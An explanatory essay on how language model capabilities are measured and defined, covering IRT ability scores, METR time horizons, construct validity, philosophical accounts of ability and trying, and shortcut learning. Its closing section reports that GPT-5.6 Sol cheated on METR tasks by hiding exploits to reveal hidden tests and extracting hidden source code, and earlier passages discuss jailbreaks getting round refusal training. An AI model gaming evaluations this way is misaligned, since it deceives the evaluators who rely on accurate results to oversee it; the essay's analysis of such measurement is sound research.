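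Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same study, show how ability measured this way differs from accuracy. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the relevant questions right. If a tester made the test harder by repeating the 699 level 5 questions many times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same. The "volume" rubric, which rates length, addresses a similar way of lowering scores. Combining ten simple sums into one question lowers scores because every sum must be right, just as exact match lowers scores on long answers, even though no single sum is harder.

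To predict success on new questions, Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier for each model, using the 18 ratings and the guessing measure as inputs. They compared it with a Llama model fine-tuned on the questions' text and with a classifier that used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meanings of words. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The figures in brackets are calibration errors, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

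| Where the test questions came from | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks used in training | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.81 (0.03) |
| New tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.74 (0.05) |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.69 (0.12) | 0.48 (0.11) |

The demand ratings ranked questions from familiar tasks no better than the fine-tuned model did, but they held up better on new benchmarks, especially in calibration. That makes them useful to someone deciding whether to trust a model with a new kind of work. Still, at an AUROC of 0.75, the method ranks a failure above a success in about a quarter of pairs. It did worse with some stronger models. For OpenAI's o1, its AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, which matters more for the much stronger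 models released since.

These figures support the ratings more directly than they support the ability profiles. Each classifier learned from a model's successes and failures which combinations of demands the model could meet, without using the model's 18 ability levels. It could therefore predict well even if a single level on each scale described the model poorly.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses only one kind of demand, which is how long a task takes a skilled person. A review of its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, explains that METR pays people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. It then fits a logistic curve to a model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If h is that length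 and t is the length of a particular task, then

P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

This is the IRT formula with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty. Because METR sets the difficulties from how long humans take on each task, it can estimate one model's ability without comparing it with other models.

In late 2025, METR published a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points are enough to fix the curve. Since 4 hours 49 minutes is 289 minutes, and odds of 80% to 20% are 4 to 1,

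a × log₂(289/27) = ln 4, so a = 1.386/3.42 ≈ 0.405

For a one-hour task, log₂(289/60) is about 2.27, and

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.405 × 2.27)) ≈ 0.71

The curve gives Opus 4.5 about a 71% chance of success on one-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks. The model therefore sometimes fails tasks shorter than its horizon of nearly five hours and sometimes completes longer ones. The curve reaches 99% only for tasks about seven seconds long, though the data can't support a precise estimate that far from the two published points.

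The low value of *a* makes the curve unusually flat. In a statement quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, METR noted that Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon it had published, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes. So which model is more capable depends on how reliable the user needs it to be. When models' slopes differ, a single level isn't enough to rank them.

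These figures are now out of date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced the original 170 tasks with 228 and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new set, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 rose to 320 minutes, but a correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' estimates by up to 20%. METR later estimated horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It also described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. A model's estimated horizon depends partly on the supply of long tasks and on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheats.

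### Estimating ability from tasks that are too easy

When several models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, their scores no longer show which is better. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether the transcripts of their correct solutions still can. For each half-year, the study took the three most able models from the previous half-year and picked out the questions that all three had answered correctly. The prediction methods received only the new models' correct answers to these easy questions and had to estimate each new model's θ on the harder questions, a value the study had measured separately with IRT.

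The best method was to have a language model compare two transcripts at a time. Averaged over 16 models in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, its squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for the baseline, which the paper reports as a 5.3-fold reduction. The baseline was weak because it gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, even though models tend to improve. But the comparison method had far lower error than three other ways of using the transcripts, whose errors ranged from 0.86 to 1.01. Much of the useful information was in the models' reasoning. Without it, the error in coding rose from 0.18 to 0.62.

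The method failed in mathematics in early 2025, when the first reasoning models in the study appeared. Because it had only older models for reference, it underestimated the new models' ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units of θ. For an item with a slope of 1, an underestimate of 2.5 units can make a 92% chance of success look like 50%. An evaluator who used the method to decide whether a new model needed stronger safeguards would have erred toward too little protection, just when a new training method had made models much more capable.

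### Construct validity

Even an accurate prediction doesn't settle whether a scale measures what its name suggests. Psychologists call this question construct validity, after a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Attributes such as intelligence have no definitive measure to check a test against, so Cronbach and Meehl argued that the evidence has to come from whether the results fit the pattern that a theory of the attribute predicts. If a test measures the ability to add, its scores should help predict whether a model can total a shopping bill, and they shouldn't change much if the tester swaps the shoppers' names. Scores should probably also fall as sums involve more carrying.

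Zhou and colleagues used their ratings to check the 20 benchmarks against two criteria. The questions in a test of logical reasoning, for example, should demand substantial and varying amounts of it, and they should demand little of anything else. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both criteria. One, based on a civil service examination, is presented as a test of logical reasoning, but its questions instead demanded substantial and varying amounts of knowledge of applied and social science. A model could fail it for lack of knowledge, and the score would look like evidence of poor reasoning.

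The criteria are stricter than some purposes require. A benchmark of only very hard logic problems would fail the first one for lack of variation, although success on it would still be good evidence of logical ability. But other work supports the concern behind the criteria. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a systematic review of several hundred language model benchmarks, found that common weaknesses in how benchmarks defined what they measured, chose tasks and scored results undermined the claims based on them.

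Anyone with access to a benchmark's full results can check for some of these weaknesses. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends item factor analysis, which identifies questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. If the questions group by format rather than by the skill they are supposed to test, the total score partly measures how well models handle those formats. The analysis requires developers to publish the result for every question, because averages don't show these groupings.

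### Whether the level names something in the model

Suppose models with a high θ do well at adding, translating and programming. One explanation is that they share some general ability that produces success in all three. Another is that training larger models on more data improves all three skills at once, even if separate processes produce them. Both explanations predict the same correlations across models, so a good statistical fit doesn't show which is correct. Burden and colleagues therefore don't treat factors extracted from a population of models as capabilities.

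Accurate predictions on new tasks are better evidence for an estimated level than a good fit to old ones. If a level inferred from some tasks predicts performance on others, it must reflect something fairly stable about the model. The transcript results add to this evidence, because the way a model solves easy questions shows traces of its ability on hard ones. But a summary of many separate skills could predict just as well as long as those skills vary together, much as a credit score predicts repayment by summarizing many facts about a borrower. The summary would stop working if fine-tuning damaged a model's addition but left its translation intact. Evidence about internal processes could help determine whether there is one ability or several.

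A model's θ also depends on which other models are in the sample. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, much as IRT does for an item. In September 2026, Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5. This 17-point gap can't be converted into a chance of success on any task without a benchmark's difficulty and slope. Scores can also shift when a model hasn't changed. One edition of Epoch's figures gives o1 142.3 and a later one gives it 142.7. That difference is trivial, but *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* cites work by Jiang and colleagues showing that the reliability of IRT estimates depends on the number and distribution of the models tested.

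Zhou and colleagues avoid this by fixing the demand levels in advance and estimating each model's abilities from its own results. The *ADELE technical blog*, written by members of the same team, defends the choice of scales by assuming that a moderate number of basic capabilities underlies all cognitive tasks. The estimates can still depend on which questions are used. Two questions at level 4 for natural science may differ in ways that none of the rubrics record, so a different set of questions at the same levels could give a different ability estimate. Half the weight in fitting each curve also goes to an artificial point that sets success to zero at level 20. Few questions in the study were at level 5 or above, so ability estimates beyond 5 depend heavily on that point. METR's horizons are also sensitive to the choice of tasks. METR attributed the changes in its estimates between the two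 versions mainly to the new tasks and random noise.

Both methods define difficulty by human performance. Zhou and colleagues use the proportion of people who could answer a question, and METR uses the time people take. But what is hard for people may not be hard for language models. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that models can solve college-level mathematics problems yet struggle with some basic arithmetic. They also left out human abilities such as processing speed, which they thought would reveal little about machines.

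They reply that the scales only have to order tasks in a way that also matters for models, which can be checked, and that models and people don't need to have the same structure of abilities. In their data, success generally fell along an S-shaped curve as demands rose, as one would expect if the human scale also applied to models. It applied better for some demands than for others. The curves were steep for attention but much flatter for knowledge of social science, where a question's level was a poorer guide to whether a model would answer correctly.

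The same check applies to METR's scale. On the curve for Opus 4.5, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by only about a third. Human time was therefore a weak guide to how difficult a task was for that model, and two tasks that each take a person an hour could have had very different chances of success.

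## Capability as what the model would do if it tried

Under the conditional account, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed when trying to do X. Because only the sums a model tries to answer count, this account can distinguish a model that refuses every sum from one that can't add.

The idea comes from the debate about free will. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, traces it to David Hume and G. E. Moore. Moore argued in 1912 that people are able to act otherwise if they would have done so had they chosen to. In this sense, someone who stayed in bed this morning could have gone for a walk, because they would have gone if they had chosen to. That can be true even if earlier events made it certain that they would stay in bed. Abilities then look much like dispositions such as solubility. A sugar lump in a dry jar is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water.

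### The simple analysis and its counterexamples

Philosophers call Moore's proposal the simple conditional analysis. In the version that uses trying, S can do X if and only if S would do X if S tried. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, illustrate its main merit with Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits a dartboard. Her next throw could hit the bullseye, and she could also say "The world is everything that is the case", though that is very unlikely. She is clearly able to say the sentence, since she would say it if she tried, but it isn't clearly true that she would hit the bullseye if she tried. So ability requires more than possibility, and an unlikely action can still be well within someone's abilities.

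The simple analysis also gives some wrong answers. In a case that Mandelkern and colleagues adapt from J. L. Austin, a skilled golfer named Jones tries an easy shot and misses. He was able to make the shot, but it isn't true that he would have made it if he had tried, because he did try. In another case, which they take from Keith Lehrer, Larry has such a phobia of red candy that nothing could induce him to take a piece. It seems false that he is able to take one, but he would presumably succeed if he tried, because he could only be trying if he didn't have the phobia. Mandelkern and colleagues aren't completely convinced by that last step. They are more confident about John, who turns down a dinner invitation by saying he isn't able to come because he is going to a movie. What he says can be true even though he would get to the dinner if he tried.

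John uses "not able" to report a commitment. Chat models often phrase refusals the same way ("I can't help with that"), so the wording of a refusal isn't evidence that the model lacks the capability.

Separating general abilities from specific ones makes some of these puzzles easier. "Mary can touch her nose with her tongue" describes a general ability, and Mandelkern and colleagues analyse such claims as claims about what holds in enough normal circumstances. In an example Harding and Sharadin discuss, someone has a vase wrapped in thick bubble wrap. The person keeps the general ability to break the vase but lacks the specific ability to break it now. Some philosophers would say that the wrapping masks the general ability, meaning that it prevents the person from exercising the ability without removing it.

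The tense of an ability report also affects its meaning. Boylan and Schultheis, in *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis*, give the example "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night", which on one prominent reading implies that he did lift it. They argue that this reading also presupposes that he tried. "The model was able to solve the problem" likewise reports one success, and a reader shouldn't take it as a general capability claim.

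### Doing one thing by trying another

Mandelkern and colleagues amend the simple analysis by adding an intermediate action. S can do X if and only if there is some action A, practically available to S, such that S would do X if S tried to do A. A can be X itself but doesn't have to be. If a gust of wind blew Jones's ball off course, but he would have made the shot if he had aimed to the right of a certain tree, then he was able to make it. Someone who breathes abnormally whenever he tries to breathe normally can still breathe normally, because he would do so if he tried, for instance, to work on a paper. Larry can't take the candy, because taking it isn't practically available to him.

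The amendment depends on what "practically available" means. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest, as a rough guide, that an action is available if the person could reasonably decide on it given the goal, which usually requires knowing that it would achieve the goal. In their example, Lizzie is in a falling plane with 100 buttons, one of which turns on the autopilot. She can press any of them but doesn't know which one works, so she would be wrong to tell the crew that she can turn on the autopilot. Yet a bystander who knows that the seventh button works can truly say that she can turn it on by pressing that button. Mandelkern and colleagues call the first reading of "can" subjective and the second objective.

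Evaluators are in much the same position as Lizzie when a prompt that would work hasn't been discovered. On the objective reading, a model can explain how to make a weapon if some jailbreak would get it to do so, even if nobody has found that jailbreak yet. Saying that a model can't do something is a very strong claim on this reading, because it means that no available action would lead to success.

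Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, argues that the amendment doesn't escape the objection based on people who, like Larry, cannot try. Kearl and Wallace (2024), in *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, argue that the best recent conditional accounts take the ability to perform basic actions for granted, and that probably no conditional account will explain what an ability is. Mandelkern and colleagues accept some circularity, since what a person can do affects what it is reasonable for them to decide. They say they want to clarify ability claims, not reduce them to something else.

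### Harding and Sharadin's definition

Harding and Sharadin set three requirements for an account of model capabilities. It should treat more reliable success as stronger evidence of a capability. It should allow a capability to stay the same when only the method of eliciting it changes, so that a poor prompt can lower performance without lowering competence. It should also explain why accidental success isn't evidence of a capability.

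They illustrate the requirements with Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. Poor light may lower his score without affecting his skill. He might also get a perfect score without the skill, because he has memorised which test vases are forgeries, or because he sorts them by condition and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Sorting by wear isn't random and would give the same results if he repeated the test, but his success is still accidental because the method would fail on a well-preserved forgery. Harding and Sharadin add that if a rule of thumb gave the right answer for every vase, it would be fair to say that Kevin can detect forgeries by using it.

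Even an accidental success counts against a claim of inability. Santorio points out in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals* that it is contradictory to say that Susie is unable to hit the dartboard on this throw but will hit it by sheer luck. One can still consistently deny that a lucky hit shows an ability. So one lucky success can refute "M cannot do this" without establishing "M can do this". A developer who has seen a model produce one working exploit can't still claim that the model is unable to produce one, whatever the explanation.

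The orthodox analysis, on which a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under some set of conditions, meets the first two requirements but not the third. Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition about trying. M can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions B under which the following conditional reliably holds across queries:

if the best explanation of M's output is that it is directed at doing X, then M succeeds in doing X.

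Harding and Sharadin use "trying" as shorthand for the first half of this conditional, and say their account doesn't depend on whether this is really trying. It doesn't require the model to have desires or a will. Saying that an output is directed at adding explains the output by a goal, and they judge such explanations by how well they predict what the model would output if the situation were different. A wrong answer can also be an attempt, so a model that outputs 56 when asked for 23 + 34 may well have been trying to add.

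### A behavioural test for trying

Harding and Sharadin propose that an output is directed at X if it changes when the input changes in ways relevant to X, and stays the same when the input changes in irrelevant ways. If X is addition and the input is "What is 23 + 34?", replacing 23 with 24 is relevant, while rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" is irrelevant. The changes should also be ones the model could encounter where people will use it.

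Given the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", a model can output the correct sum without trying to add. If it is following the instruction, it will still output 57 when 24 replaces 23. If the instruction is instead to output a random number between 50 and 60, the answer will probably change when "plus" replaces "+", even though the sum stays the same. The tester can also check directly whether the model is repeating the number in the instruction. If it is, changing that 57 to another number should change the output, and changing "output" to "say" should not.

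Applied literally, the test is too easy to pass. A model that multiplied the two numbers would count as trying to add, because its answer would change when the numbers changed and stay the same when only the wording changed. To rule out multiplication, the tester has to compare it with addition on a question where the two would produce different patterns, as in the table below.

| Question | Adds | Outputs 57 as instructed | Multiplies | Adds, then adds one |
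|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 + 34 | 57 | 57 | 782 | 58 |
| 23 plus 34 | 57 | 57 | 782 | 58 |
| 24 + 34 | 58 | 57 | 816 | 59 |
| 24 + 33 | 57 | 57 | 792 | 58 |

Replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 33 changes the product but not the sum. The last column is harder to deal with. If a model always gives one more than the sum, its answer changes exactly when an adding model's does. Taken literally, the test implies that this model tries to add and fails every time, so it can't add. But "gives one more than the sum" predicts its answers perfectly, so if we go by the best explanation of those answers, the model was doing something other than adding. It probably had to work out the sum to answer this way. Harding and Sharadin offer the test as only one way of applying their definition, and the definition gives the better result here.

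The tester also has to edit the prompt directly. One prompting strategy works out the sum itself and writes "Repeat this number: 57". If the tester changes the query to (24, 34) and runs the strategy again, the prompt becomes "Repeat this number: 58", and a model that only copies would pass by changing its output to 58. Harding and Sharadin claim that their condition about trying rules out prompts that give away the answer. This is true only if the tester edits the text that reaches the model, for instance by asking it to repeat 61 when the sum is still 57.

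If the prompt contains a table of all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, the tester also needs to check whether the model is adding or looking up the answer. The tester can change the row for 23 + 34 to read 58. A model that looks up the answer will then output 58, while one that adds will output 57.

Random sampling can also change a model's answer. If a model gives 57 with probability 0.6 and 67 with probability 0.4, whatever the wording, two samples will agree only 52% of the time, so a single change of answer after a rewording is weak evidence that the wording mattered. The tester should either take the most likely answer each time or compare the probabilities of the answers before and after the rewording.

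### From attempts to a verdict

Harding and Sharadin build an evaluation protocol on this test. As in an ordinary evaluation, the tester decides what counts as doing X, generates many queries, and runs them under several sets of background conditions. The tester then checks each output with a test for trying that was fixed in advance and discards every output that fails. Under this protocol, the model can do X if and only if it reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under at least one set of conditions.

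Suppose a model receives 1,000 addition queries under one set of conditions, attempts 700 of them and gets 630 right. It gets none of the other 300 right, because its outputs for those are refusals or changes of subject. Then

P(success) = 630/1,000 = 63%

P(success | attempt) = 630/700 = 90%

If the threshold is 80%, the model can't add under these conditions on the performance account, but it can on the conditional account. The 63% matters to anyone who can't change the conditions. Someone who wants to know whether a better prompt would help should care about the gap, which comes entirely from the 300 queries the model didn't attempt.

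The 90% success rate covers only the sums that the model attempted, and it may not apply to the rest. If the model had attempted the other 300, its success rate on the full set could have been anywhere from 63% (all of them wrong) to 93% (all of them right). The lower figure is realistic if the model tends to skip hard sums, such as those that need a carry. Harding and Sharadin partly anticipate this problem. They say that the evidence is better the more queries the model attempts, and they warn against capability claims when it tries only on a very narrow range of them. Checking whether the discarded queries are harder than the others would help.

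The test for trying also introduces a less obvious bias. A model that can do a sum will probably give the same answer however the question is worded, but one that can't do it reliably may answer 67 to one wording and 47 to another. The test will then classify its wrong answer as a non-attempt. Failed attempts are therefore more likely than successful ones to be discarded. If 150 of the 300 discarded outputs were really failed attempts, the success rate would be 630 out of 850, or 74%, which is below the 80% threshold. Just 88 such mistakes would be enough for the model to miss the threshold. A tester should therefore read a sample of the discarded outputs, since refusals and answers that are off by ten are both easy to recognise.

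Reporting the best result from several sets of conditions also inflates the measured success rate. Suppose a model's true success rate is 78% under each of 20 prompts, and the tester gives it 100 sums with each prompt. At least one prompt will almost certainly reach 80% by chance. The usual remedy is to choose the best prompt on one set of queries and measure its success rate on another.

Separating attempts from successes can also explain why a prompt works. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in a prompt help partly by getting the model to try the intended task instead of another. They think that telling a model to reason step by step makes its attempts more likely to succeed without affecting whether it tries. In the example, raising the share of queries attempted from 70% to 95% would raise the overall score from 63% to about 86%, with no change in how well the model adds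 when it tries. GPT-3's improvement on two-digit sums when given worked examples could have come from more attempts, better attempts or both, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

### Filters and refusals

Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect content filter, which stops every output that amounts to doing some harmful X. The model and filter together can't do X, but the model itself keeps its general ability, which the filter masks as bubble wrap masks the ability to break a vase.

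Refusal training is different because it changes the weights. But Harding and Sharadin think that, for most capabilities, the usual training from human feedback changes how often a model tries rather than how well it does when it tries. They point out that this training makes few updates compared with earlier training, that its algorithms penalise large departures from the original model's behaviour, and that jailbreaks can get around it. They also cite evidence that further fine-tuning easily undoes it.

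If the model never tries under any conditions that the tester has used, the success rate among attempts is 0/0, which is undefined. The conditional "if it tries, it succeeds" is better read as a claim about what would happen if the model did try. Harding and Sharadin can't mean the conditional of elementary logic, which is true whenever the model doesn't try, because then a model that never tried anything would have every capability. Their protocol has no separate step for a model with no attempts, but the natural verdict is that the test was uninformative. They suggest that when attempts are scarce, evaluators might instead look for evidence in the model's internal states.

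Perfect refusal training is the hardest case for the account. Suppose that, after training, no prompt can get a model to try to produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin agree that it would be natural to say the training had removed the ability. Yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, just as it may be true that Larry would succeed in taking the candy if he tried. In a footnote, they say they are unsure whether the conditional has a definite truth value in this case, since their notion of trying is so thin. Their main reply is that they can adopt the amendment from Mandelkern and colleagues if they need it. Under that amendment, the perfectly trained model would lack the ability because no action practically available to it would lead to hate speech.

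The amendment also fits some jailbreaks. A model might refuse to add but be willing to fill in the total on a shopping bill for items costing 23 and 34. It would then add by trying to do something else. Harding and Sharadin hardly need the amendment here, though, because their behavioural test already counts filling in the total as trying to add: the total changes when a price changes but not when the shopper's name changes.

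### Availability and propensity

A language model can't reasonably decide on an action in the way that Lizzie can, so Harding and Sharadin need another definition of availability. They propose that an action is available to a text-only model to the extent that the model is likely to perform it. In symbols, the availability of action A under conditions B and input x is

Σ P(y | x, B)

where the sum runs over all output strings y that count as performing A. If no string counts as performing A, then A isn't available at all.

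Availability depends on the input, so something a model rarely does in ordinary use can still be highly available to it under other conditions. The definition therefore avoids the simplest way of reducing capability to propensity. For example, a model may attempt sums 0.1% of the time when users ask politely and 95% of the time after a jailbreak. Its propensity to add in ordinary use is low, but adding is highly available to it after the jailbreak. Similarly, Susie will probably never say "The world is everything that is the case" unprompted, but she would very likely say it if someone asked her to repeat it.

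The problem is greater if availability comes in degrees and the degree affects the verdict. In the worked example, suppose the chance of an attempt is 0.7 and an attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. Weighting success by availability gives 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, which is the score on the performance account, so the conditional account would lose the feature that distinguished it. To keep that feature, availability has to be a separate requirement with its own minimum. The model then counts as able to do X if some suitable action has availability above the minimum and reliably leads to X.

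Harding and Sharadin don't set a minimum probability for an action to count as available. At any temperature above zero, the usual rule for converting scores into probabilities gives every possible token some chance, however small. Without a minimum, then, anything a model could do by writing text is in principle available, even after perfect refusal training. But a high minimum would make capability depend too much on the model's propensity to attempt the task. Suppose the best known jailbreak gets a model to attempt some harmful task 10% of the time, and 90% of its attempts succeed. A minimum of 50% would imply that the model can't do the task, although someone who asked 30 times would have a 94% chance of at least one success. Like the limit on k in pass@k, the minimum for a dangerous task should depend on how many attempts an attacker could make.

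Propensity therefore bears on whether a model has a capability only when attempts are very rare even under the most favourable conditions. It is then plausible that the model has lost the ability, though a tester could never confirm that refusal training is perfect, because an untried prompt might still work. Harding and Sharadin recommend measuring and reporting the propensity to try when people care how often a model will do X in practice. In the worked example, reporting that the model tried 70% of the time and was correct in 90% of its attempts would be more informative than saying that it can or cannot add.

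Defining availability by probability may also help with Kearl and Wallace's objection. A conditional account of human abilities relies on the assumption that people can perform basic actions such as moving a finger. For a language model, the comparable step is producing a string of tokens. The model's scores and the sampling rule determine the probability of each string, so there is no need to assume a further ability to produce it.

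### Where the test runs out

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that their behavioural test can't distinguish two capabilities that never differ in behaviour. For example, it couldn't distinguish genuine understanding of language from sensitivity to which words occur together if both produced the same outputs under all conditions. In a simpler case, a model could store all 8,100 sums of two-digit numbers in its weights or compute each sum as needed, and no two-digit query would show which it was doing. This may not matter much if the claim covers only two-digit sums, since Kevin can count as detecting forgeries by a rule that works for every vase. A claim about addition in general could be tested with three-digit sums, which would expose the stored table.

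The test also fails when every change to the input is relevant. This may be true of translation, where rewording the original sentence changes the right translation. Harding and Sharadin concede this, and add that it can be hard to say how much rewording is enough to rule out memorised answers. A tester could replace "dog" with "cat" and check whether the translation changes only in the right place. This would still compare explanations by their predictions, as the definition requires, but the tester would need to know the target language well.

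Other accounts of ability don't involve trying. Santorio notes that people say steel is able to withstand a pressure of 100 tons, although steel doesn't act. On his account, S is able to do A only if some state of S is causally sufficient for A in suitable background circumstances. An expert's intention to throw is sufficient for hitting the target when no gust of wind interferes, while a beginner also needs luck. This account suits language models well because we can apply it without deciding whether they are agents. It also excludes a model that picks tokens at random. It less clearly excludes the model told to output 57, at least on a single occasion. If the prompt is part of the background, the model's disposition to follow instructions is sufficient for it to output the correct sum. The tester would still have to vary the numbers to discover that the success was accidental.

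Jaster defends what she calls the success view, on which having an ability means succeeding in a sufficient proportion of possible situations. Applied to models, this view would differ from Harding and Sharadin's definition in how much one good prompt counts. Suppose a model reliably adds when it tries under one of 50 prompts, and reliably fails when it tries under the other 49. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, it can add. On the success view, the answer depends on which situations count and how much weight each receives. If the 50 prompts count equally, a success rate of 2% is unlikely to be enough. Harding and Sharadin's definition seems better suited to dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can search for the one prompt that works and reuse it. The success view is closer to what most people mean when they say a colleague can add.

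## Success without the capability and failure despite it

A student can cheat and pass an exam without knowing the subject, or panic and fail despite knowing it well. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use these cases to show that performance can overstate or understate competence. They complain that language model researchers usually guard only against giving a model too much credit. But wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability can do as much harm as crediting it with a useful capability it doesn't have.

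### Shortcuts that pass the usual test

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a leading language model at the time, on a standard set of these questions called MNLI. BERT then got 84% of MNLI's test questions right.

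McCoy and colleagues suspected that BERT was answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this shortcut gives the right answer if the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" but the wrong one if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". Training on MNLI would rarely penalize a model for using the shortcut, because it gave the right answer on 2,158 of the 2,419 training examples where it applied, or 89%.

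To find out, they built a test called HANS, with 10,000 sentence pairs for each of three versions of the shortcut. Each version gives the right answer for half of its pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. They used only verbs that had appeared at least 50 times in the relevant constructions in MNLI, so that unfamiliar grammar couldn't explain a failure. The table shows BERT's accuracy on the pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%.

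| The model answers "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Pair on which this fails | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| made up of words from the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors | 16% |
| an unbroken run of words from the premise | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced | 4% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept | 16% |

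BERT was almost always right on the pairs where the shortcut works, so its average over all of HANS was a little above 50%. That score looks like guessing, although BERT was following a rule quite consistently. To see this, the evaluator has to score the pairs where the shortcut works separately from those where it fails. Similarly, only sums that need carrying can reveal that a model never carries.

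BERT evidently had some of the grammatical information it needed for HANS but didn't use it. McCoy and colleagues cite work by Goldberg in which BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling the subject of a sentence from the object. Yet it scored 0% on HANS pairs that swapped the two. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data reduced the problem. BERT's MNLI score therefore overstated its ability at inference, though its HANS score, taken alone, could lead readers to underestimate its knowledge of grammar.

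### Memorised answers and unfamiliar questions

A model can also succeed by remembering answers. The Tübingen cause-effect pairs are 108 pairs of quantities, and the task is to decide which quantity in each pair affects the other. Some language models do this very accurately. *Causal Parrots* (2023) argues that their accuracy doesn't show that they can infer causes, especially when they never see the measurements for each pair. A model that has read that altitude affects temperature can give the right answer from the names alone. It may even have read the dataset, which is public. The dataset's creators don't guarantee that all its answers are correct, so a very high score could partly reflect agreement with their mistakes.

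Whether this counts as success without the capability depends on what X is. If X is saying which of two familiar quantities affects the other, remembering the answer is a valid way to do it, but if X is working out causes from new data, the test provides little evidence of it. The line between memory and skill is also not always sharp. Harding and Sharadin point out that a model may need to represent more abstract structure to compress the statistics of a large body of text.

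One way to check for memorisation is to compare a model's performance on questions it saw in training with its performance on questions it didn't. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) made this comparison with causal questions, counting a question as seen if its text appeared in The Pile, a large public training corpus. The models did no better on the seen questions. This is some evidence that their successes didn't come from memorisation, but the paper notes that a model doesn't necessarily remember text in the corpus, and it cites research suggesting that reliable memorisation takes 100 or more repetitions. A fairer test would compare unseen questions with ones repeated that often. The results also don't show whether the models had failed to learn causal patterns or had learned them and failed to apply them.

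Another check is to alter the questions. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but performs at chance on tests from other instructors. The tutor might reasonably suspect that the student cheated or memorised reused questions. Critics of language models often argue the same way. A model with a capability should succeed on every kind of task for which that capability is enough, so if a small change to the task makes the model fail, we should be less confident that it has the capability.

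Grzankowski and colleagues accept this reasoning only when no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with having the capability. People also fail in predictable ways. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" even though they know the story is about Noah, and nobody concludes from this mistake that they don't know the story.

A failure is weaker evidence against a capability when a capable model would often fail the same question. Suppose a model that has only memorised sums fails a reworded sum 90% of the time, and a model that can add fails it 10% of the time because the wording confuses it. One failure then multiplies the odds in favour of memorisation by nine. If more awkward wording makes the model that can add fail half the time, while the other still fails 90% of the time, one failure multiplies those odds by only 1.8.

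### GPT-5.6 Sol and the value of a cheating run

METR (2026) had to decide how to score successes achieved by cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task forbids. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one case, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

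The model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, depends enormously on how METR counts these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

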